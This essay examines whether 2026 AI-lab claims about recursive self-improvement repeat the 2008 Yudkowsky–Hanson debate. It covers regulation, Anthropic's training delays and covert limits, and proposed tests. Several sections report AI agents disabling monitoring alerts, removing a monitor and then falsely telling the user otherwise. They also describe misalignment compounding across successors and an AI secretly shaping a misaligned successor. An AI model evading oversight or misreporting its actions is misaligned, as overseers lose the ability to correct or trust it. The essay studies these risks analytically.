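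David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks the executives want something from government. He called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. He argued that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which suit a company with a single family of models but not the many small custom models that businesses now use. If compliance costs $20 million, for example, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and twice the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million.

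Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, attributes a commercial motive to Anthropic, arguing that unless its revenue keeps accelerating, it can't afford for AI to stop being an effective oligopoly. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

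Whether the charge fits depends on what the law would cover. Amodei's proposals are for "frontier" AI, the most capable models, so a business that adapts a small model would mostly escape them. The rules might not stay that narrow, because safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen point out. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the rules. His proposals could still help Anthropic, but a company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for a single weak national law and immunity from lawsuits.

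*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks also asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, and Amodei answers that only a law can make everyone comply. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the autumn's interest in AI reform, was "orchestrated". That claim needs separate evidence, such as messages between Coxon and the company, because events would have looked much the same if Coxon had acted alone.

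If the warnings are a campaign to win over Washington, the campaign is going badly. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability there, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against Sacks's claim, because companies do persist with campaigns that fail.

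El Louadi (2025) makes a more sweeping version of the charge in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that talk of extinction distracts people from lost jobs, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, and lets those companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety. He adds that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described it. He also notes, as evidence of diminishing returns, that yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold.

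The benchmark is a poor choice because nobody can score above 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. The sixty-year absence is also weak evidence about machines that can do AI research, since none existed for most of that time. METR has since found that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled from October 2025, a month before El Louadi's paper. His complaint about distraction may still hold, because legislators have limited time and can neglect present harms for the sake of a future danger even if that danger is real.

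### Publishing what they measure

The labs say they are telling the public what they have found. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that sharing detailed analyses of risk with the public improves society's oversight of AI. The best evidence for the labs' explanation is how much they have published that an advertiser would leave out. In its June essay, Anthropic cautioned readers about the essay's most impressive figure and included results in which researchers beat its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described their own agents breaking into other people's systems.

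Last August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not doubled the company's pace of research, when its private estimate was only just below double. No simple explanation fits this well, because a company trying to sound as impressive as possible would have published that estimate, and so would one that simply published what it measured. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's strongest evidence. It probably reports its figures honestly, but it chooses which ones to publish.

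The executives' motives matter much less for claims that other people can check. Sunlight causes skin cancer even though sunscreen manufacturers have a financial reason to say so. Likewise, METR would still have found scores rising about 1.9 times as fast if Amodei had got the idea of self-improving AI from a novel, or repeated it only to sell shares. Anyone disputing that figure has to find a fault in the index, the models or the analysis.

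Motive matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as a forecast about unreleased models or a passage that Anthropic has blacked out. It is reasonable to discount these if the speaker gains from being believed. An idea's origin can affect which questions people ask, as it did when testers looked for self-replication first, but it doesn't affect whether a model passes the test.

### How much did slowing down cost?

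The labs' actions are better evidence of what they believe than their statements. In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published the essay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when most executives would prefer not to tell new shareholders that the next product will be late.

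Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in work meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

A reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished one pretraining run and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which is harder to explain as a normal gap between runs.

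The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used its model to estimate how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

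The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new frontier model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60- to 90-day wait, the estimates are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These are medians of very wide ranges.

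The estimate of two to three days doesn't show that the delay was an empty gesture. An act is evidence of sincerity if the person doing it gives up a lot, whether or not it helps anyone else. Someone who gives a month's salary to a useless charity is probably sincere. But the estimate does give some support to a cynical reading. If six weeks barely affects when Anthropic's models become dangerous, it may also barely affect when they become valuable, in which case the company gave up less than Amodei suggests.

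Caution may also benefit a lab commercially. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a well-publicised delay brings in staff and perhaps sales, which offset part of its cost. A secret delay would be better evidence of belief, but outsiders wouldn't know about it.

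An older example is harder to explain as marketing, though the account comes from Amodei himself. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT first and got most of the public's attention. Anthropic was then a small company with no product to promote, so it had less to gain from looking careful, and a delay was a bigger risk to its business.

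On balance, pure marketing is a poor explanation of Anthropic's behaviour, but the delays are too small to show that the company puts safety ahead of its competitive position. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but that promise requires nothing of the company unless it reaches that conclusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September, after some earlier slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", with companies using the extra time to put serious controls in place. A 14-day rule is more predictable than a one-off delay, though Anthropic can drop it at any time.

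### The limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden restriction, described on page 13 of a 319-page safety document. Users who asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them, would get a deliberately weakened answer without being told. For requests restricted under its biology and hacking limits, the model openly passed the user to a less powerful one. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

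Willison (2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic gave two reasons: recent models could speed up their own development, and using Claude to build competing models already broke the company's terms of service. The first comes straight from the argument about self-improvement, and Willison found it "pretty science-fiction". The second is a company's ordinary commercial interest in not training its rivals. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was worried about competitors, especially in China.

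*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects reactions from researchers, who were furious within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI accused Anthropic of still using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible. It kept the limits in place, though Willison thought it should have dropped them too.

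The restriction was secret, so it doesn't fit the idea that talk of self-improvement is just advertising. But a company that sincerely feared self-improving AI and trusted only itself would have restricted rivals in this way, and so would a company that wanted a monopoly. Telling these motives apart depends on whether the company accepts similar limits on itself. Howard said in June that Anthropic did not. The 14-day wait in November is a first step towards such limits, but it is short, while outsiders face a standing restriction.

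Hidden limits also make the evidence less reliable. Suppose a university group had tested Fable 5 on AI research on its first day and found it disappointing. The group couldn't have known whether the result reflected the model's ability or Anthropic's limits. A lab that wants people to judge its claims by the evidence can't secretly weaken its model on the tasks those claims are about.

### Heirs who disagree

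Amodei rejects much of the old argument for doom. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He accepted that AI might come to seek power but not that it must. He argued that people who think it must tacitly assume an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He wrote that real models are much more complicated, with many humanlike motives learned from their training text.

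*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, objects that nobody had hidden the idea that AI would be single-minded, because it was "a carefully argued conclusion". The objection is historically right. Omohundro spent much of his case explaining why self-improvement would turn an inconsistent machine into a single-minded one, though Bostrom had doubts about that step. Amodei is also right that observations of real models should count. So far they don't clearly favour either side. The agents in AISI's test had no lasting goals of their own, but Mythos 5 pursued an assigned goal more single-mindedly than Amodei's description would suggest.

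In the November essay, Amodei goes further and says that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, unlike a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and calls the safety standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

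People closer to the early writing mostly want AI development to stop. At MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications. It would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research, with inspections because the parties don't trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much the same in their book. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks fail. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. His group had proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

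Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. On this point he is closer to Yudkowsky in 2000, who wanted a well-meaning team to reach the goal before something worse happened, than to Yudkowsky today. But Yudkowsky's plan in 2000 was for supporters to fight regulation and evade it if they lost, whereas Amodei is asking for regulation. Amodei also denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

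The LessWrong reader RogerDearnaley explained why someone who fears disaster might keep building anyway. Suppose the future has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first, and 60 per cent if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, staying in the race raises the overall chance from 60 to about 67 per cent. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both figures by ten points, the overall chance is about 57 per cent and Anthropic would do better to stop.

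Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz thinks this harm outweighs the strategy's benefits. They could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about the strategy, because no benchmark measures how much one company speeds up another. For the same reason, an outsider can't infer that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their own warnings just because the company keeps building.

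### Fast progress without superintelligence

One can also accept the labs' evidence of rapid progress without accepting the rationalists' picture of where it leads. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, described AI as normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. It contrasts this view with treating AI as something like a separate species, and cites Bostrom as an example of the latter. In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, STABL, with an updated version of the position.

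In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart people's views by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take the power seriously but not the obstacles. Defenders of the status quo do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

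Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic answers that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials, but ask how people could safely make them faster.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most such tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has advanced rapidly on these. The group sees a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. When it had advanced AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This result is compatible with METR's finding, which applied to well-specified tasks. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with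 better models. It would seriously weaken the group's position if reviewers started accepting the papers, so this position is easier to check than most in the dispute.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument about obstacles works better for medicine than for AI research. A hospital can't use a new drug until regulators approve it, but a lab can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training, unless the lab has promised to wait 14 days. Within a lab, their argument therefore has to rely on the chasm, and the lab may not need to close that completely if people keep choosing the problems and AI does the rest.

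Their practical advice depends less on who is right about this. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better off whether the cause is a criminal, a superintelligence or an AI agent that mistook the hospital for part of an exercise.

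## How can one tell whether a claim follows the old writing?

Like the early writers, Amodei expects AI to build its own successors, but he rejects their picture of a single-minded machine, so calling him either their follower or their opponent would be misleading. A claim can follow earlier writing in its wording, its content or its reasoning, or in any combination of these.

Shared vocabulary is the easiest sign to find but the weakest evidence that a claim follows the old writing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use Good's phrase, but they expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade even if AI software never enters a loop of improving itself. Their forecast requires only AI that can stand in for human researchers. People in the same discussion may also use the same term to mean different things. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive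 Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group at a safety event in October whose members had to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement (RSI). They soon had to ask what counted as RSI, including whether it would count if people still did some of the steps, or if they only supplied hardware and approved what the AI proposed.

An old claim can also return under a new name. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "Handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, including the reviews and the final decisions. It warns of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem. Omohundro's chess robot protected its goal from correction for much the same reason. But the paper also has evidence that Omohundro lacked, such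 as alignment tests that failed to tell ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

One can test whether a claim's reasons are old by removing every reason that was already available at the end of 2008 and seeing what is left. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled remains in full. Very little remains of OpenAI's 2023 explanation for testing GPT-4, that seeking power helps with most objectives. A claim repeats the old argument if it has the same content and the same reasons, and revises it if the content has changed. It has separate grounds if the new reasons are enough to support it by themselves, even if Good could have written the conclusion.

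### Eight points of comparison

The claim that the labs believe in an intelligence explosion is too vague to compare with the old writing, so the table splits the idea into eight points and sets out two positions from 2008. Yudkowsky's posts that year were mostly about speed, so his last three entries draw on his other writing, mainly *Creating Friendly AI*. Hanson invented a company, UberTool, as an example of a plan he doubted, so the right-hand column mixes the company's plan with his opinion of it.

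| Point | Yudkowsky | Hanson's UberTool |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | One AI's own program, and later its grasp of AI theory | A set of tools that help to make one another |
| Who directs it | Programmers at first, then the AI | The company's staff |
| How fast | Weeks or hours | A burst that usually fades |
| Is there a sudden jump? | Yes, from any of several causes | Unlikely within one company |
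| Does one project pull ahead? | Yes | The company plans to, but Hanson doubts it can |
| Where goals come from | The programmers, before takeoff | The owners |
| What loss of control looks like | An AI with the wrong goal overpowers everyone | No machine disobeys; at worst one company dominates the economy |
| Remedy | Get the goal right first | Leaks, rivals and suppliers hold the company back |

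*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on self-improving agents by what improves and who supplies the feedback, two questions very like the first two in the table. The thing that improves may be a single answer, the model's weights, the software around the model, the environment it practises in, or the "improver", meaning whatever proposes and selects the changes. The focus on feedback is a useful refinement because an AI can design every experiment while people still decide what counts as success, as they did in Anthropic's April project.

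If a statement does not address one of the eight points, the reader should record the omission. Otherwise, a reader who knows the old story may be tempted to fill the gap with it.

### Three statements from 2026

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that "the rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models could compound" as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Anthropic describes this risk in the most advanced of the essay's three futures, alongside the more hopeful possibility that the models will be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they can't.

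The next table compares Anthropic's sentence with the warning in GovAI's September paper that years of progress could be compressed into months, and with OpenAI's October report of agents that weakened the company's monitoring. Each entry begins with the 2008 position that the claim is closer to, or with "neither".

| Point | June: misalignment compounds | September: years in months | October: weakened monitoring |
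|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | Neither: a line of successor models | UberTool: a lab's whole research process, but the toolmakers improve too | Silent |
| Who directs it | Yudkowsky: mostly the models | Yudkowsky: people at first, then AI | UberTool: people set the task |
| How fast | Neither: as fast as computing power and new methods allow | Neither: ten times today's pace after about a year and a half | Silent |
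| Sudden jump | UberTool: no, flaws become gradually more frequent | Neither: no single leap, but ever shorter doublings | Silent |
| One project ahead | UberTool: a lab that pauses alone can lose its lead | Neither: possible but not assumed | Silent |
| Where goals come from | Neither: training that earlier models carry out | Neither: the same, with a risk that a misaligned model "poisons" it | Neither: the user's task, plus habits that nobody has explained |
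| Loss of control | Neither: flaws spread and people understand them less | Yudkowsky: systems that people can't contain, at worst extinction | Neither: two weakened safeguards and one false denial |
| Remedy | Neither: a slowdown that labs can verify | Neither: reporting, audits and ways to slow the work | Neither: monitors that are harder to disable |

#### June

Anthropic's sentence matches Yudkowsky most closely on who directs the work. On loss of control, it describes a flaw that grows, which he didn't emphasise, rather than a machine with a plan. "Compound" is also a stronger word than it looks, because it requires each model to pass on more misalignment than it inherited, though it doesn't require progress to speed up. If a hypothetical model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and each generation doubles the rate, the tenth successor misbehaves in practically every task. If each generation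 instead adds another one in 1,000, the tenth misbehaves in 11 tasks out of 1,000, and if each halves the rate, in about one in a million.

The essay does not measure that multiplier. Anthropic's newer models had lower attack rates in AISI's tests, which is weak evidence that the multiplier is below 1. But the models may have noticed they were being tested, and people were still directing the training.

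Elsewhere in the essay Anthropic sounds more like Hanson. It expects everyday life to keep much of its usual pace even after full RSI, because extra intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Conitzer says this is much milder than what some people expect, such as AI that builds its own factories or thinks in ways no person can follow. It is also very different from Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI orders proteins by mail and soon has more industry than everybody else.

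The remedy least resembles the writing from 2008. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Whether verification would be enough depends on the risk. In a small game of Conitzer's, two labs each gain 1 from starting RSI, and both lose 1.5 if anyone starts it, with no further loss if both do. Each lab gets 0 if neither starts and −0.5 if both do, while a lab that holds back alone gets −1.5. A lab that is sure its rival will hold back will do the same, because starting alone would give it −0.5 instead of 0, so verification may be enough in this case.

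Now suppose that each lab that starts reduces both labs' payoffs by 0.75, and that these losses add up. A lab whose rival holds back can still gain 0.25 by starting, so it has a reason to cheat even if it trusts its rival completely. An agreement would therefore need penalties as well as inspectors. Yudkowsky's 2008 remedy didn't involve such an agreement, because he expected the first successful project to determine the outcome.

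#### September

The September paper starts from a whole research organisation, similar to UberTool, whose products make it better at research. But its toolmakers are AI systems, so they improve along with the tools. Yudkowsky made this exception in his reply to Hanson, and GovAI uses nearly the same point to explain why this loop might differ from earlier ones, such as chips that help design better chips. As AI takes over more tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the work.

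The argument is therefore close to Yudkowsky's reply, but the evidence is new. The paper cites estimates of r based on historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1, where progress would fade.

From these estimates the paper calculates what might follow if AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way:

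1. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate.
2. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This is fast enough to alarm governments, but progress would take more than a year to reach that speed, whereas Yudkowsky's takeoff would have been over in weeks. The paper also leaves open the question on which he and Hanson disagreed most. It warns that a modest lead could become decisive, but adds that the spread of AI abilities to other companies and states might prevent that.

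#### October

The October cases concern ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. The other agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user it had not done so. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe.

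OpenAI's account does not address four of the eight points, including everything about speed. It overlaps with the old writing only in describing an agent that interferes with the people overseeing it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz interprets problems that OpenAI disclosed as early forms of instrumental convergence, because the models got around restrictions to finish their tasks. That is a fair description, though over-persistence would also explain the behaviour.

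### Rewriting oneself or building a successor

Conitzer defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI designing a better AI, which in turn designs a better one. On this point, he and the labs are closer to Good in 1965 than to Yudkowsky in 2008, who reserved the term for a machine that edits itself.

The online post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the two versions easy and hard. In the easy version, AIs replace human researchers and develop better AI. In the hard version, an AI changes its own design, not just its weights, while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The writer suspects that neural networks may never be able to do this.

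In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) give a reason for that suspicion. A system that rewrites all of itself needs an adequate description of itself, and they find no evidence that today's language models have one. Existing systems do revise their own prompts, stored memories, weights or surrounding code, but their gains usually level off after a few rounds, much as EURISKO's did. The better systems still depend on outside tests to tell good changes from bad. This is a problem for the 2008 picture but much less of one for a lab, which can train a successor on new data without any model understanding itself.

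Building a successor gives people more time and a separate system to test before they use it, but it also raises the question of whether the successor will share its maker's goals. The online post claims that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment because the AI creates no successor. A commenter asked how creating a new version of yourself differs from creating a successor, and the post has no good answer. It defines hard RSI so that the goals survive. A real machine that redesigned itself would have to ensure that they did, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does with its proofs. Keeping the goals unchanged also protects only the AI, since goals that were bad for people before the change are still bad afterwards.

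The distinction between a machine that rewrites itself and one that builds successors matters less once a successor has to inherit its maker's goals. In both cases, the machine must check that the next version will have the same goals. If it can do this reliably, the two are equally dangerous or safe for people, apart from any difference in how long each round takes.

An AI that can't align its successor has a reason to wait if it cares about the successor's goals, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. The online post expresses the hope that such an AI would help people solve alignment and slow the race, since a superintelligence with other goals would threaten both the AI and people. But the AI might also work on the problem in secret for its own benefit. A commenter gives the example of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which is already misaligned when it designs Agent-5.

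A machine whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to wait. It will train whatever successor the task calls for, and it may pass on its flaws unplanned, through the data it writes or the tests it weakens. Anthropic's June sentence fits this case well. People would have to catch the flaws, but they review very little. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff review about 50, which they estimate is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. They also say that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin with today's agents.

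### Four ways to get it wrong

A caricature of the old view, in which a lone program wakes up and rewrites itself overnight, makes it easy to show that labs have abandoned it. Yudkowsky's posts also covered extra hardware, sudden insights and an AI that takes over the work of AI researchers, and that last idea persists in every lab. People also read the caricature into new claims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says that innovation will speed up from months to "literally seconds" because AI will continuously modify its own code, though it admits that Anthropic's essay doesn't discuss this. In the essay, models build successors and the supply of computing power limits the pace.

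Defenders and critics can both rewrite an old view to fit what happened later. Soares wrote in 2022 that the lesson had never been to expect seed AI, and a reader could check this against the Institute's own website from 2006. The safest habit for both sides is to write down what an old text predicted, with its date, before looking at what happened. Hanson doubted that one small team could outpace the rest of the world, and it would be unfair to him, or too generous, to treat this as a forecast about companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

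Shared vocabulary proves little about whether a claim follows the old writing. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes companies and engineers taking advantage of the sudden prominence of the term "RSI" after Anthropic's essay. OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of RSI in its systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. An engineer who uses the term today may have picked it up from a competitor's announcement. Even "FOOM" is weak evidence, since Smith used it in his introduction to Naam's essay to describe what many AI people believe, just before Naam argued against it.

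**One measurement is used to support the whole argument.** Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on the way to a catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. If an argument has four independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument has a 24 per cent chance. A new measurement that makes one step certain raises this to 34 per cent, which is still far from proof. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is evidence about speed, not about where a model's goals come from. Beliefs about speed also don't determine beliefs about control. Christiano, who now warns of a takeover, had long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

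### Observations that would separate the accounts

AI is nearing the point where Yudkowsky's own 2008 test can be applied. The test is whether people can raise an AI smoothly past human level without an explosion. AI has beaten human experts on some research problems, but according to GovAI, GPT-6 still fails debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If models matched the best researchers at everything and progress then stayed steady for two or three years, that would be strong evidence against the 2008 account. The September account could still be correct with a lower value of r.

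Once AI does all the research, the time software efficiency takes to double will help distinguish these predictions, provided that the lab keeps its number of chips fixed. GovAI's central figures imply successive doublings of about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. The 2008 account implies several doublings within weeks. If Naam is right, each doubling will take much longer than the last.

A lab could also test whether its models are improving as improvers. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

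X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

where X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback, I is the improver and k counts the rounds. The lab would give an old model and a new one the same X, the same feedback and the same chips, let each act as the improver, and compare the systems they produce. Yudkowsky and GovAI would both expect the new model to build a clearly better system. If it scores higher on ordinary tasks but builds nothing better, the lab has something more like Engelbart's tools.

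To tell whether one project is pulling ahead, one can watch how the gap between competitors changes as automation increases. GovAI cites an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. Yudkowsky's account predicts that some leader's advantage will grow rapidly once its AI takes over the research. Hanson's predicts that leaks, shared methods and common suppliers will keep the gap small, even if everyone speeds up. The comparison has to include models that labs keep to themselves, or a growing lead could stay hidden.

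Goals are harder to observe, but researchers could plant a harmless quirk in a small model, such as a preference for one programming language, and have it train a line of successors. If the old argument about protecting goals is right, a capable enough model should try to pass the quirk on and resist an instruction to remove it. A model that merely persists at its task should remove it when told. If Anthropic's worry is right, quirks like this could become more common with each generation even if no model tries to preserve them.

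The same approach would help with monitoring. In both October cases, the agent could read its instructions as a reason to weaken the monitor. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and it could include tasks that the monitor doesn't hinder. An over-persistent agent should then leave the monitor alone, while an agent that wants to avoid correction would still have a reason to switch it off, whatever its task.
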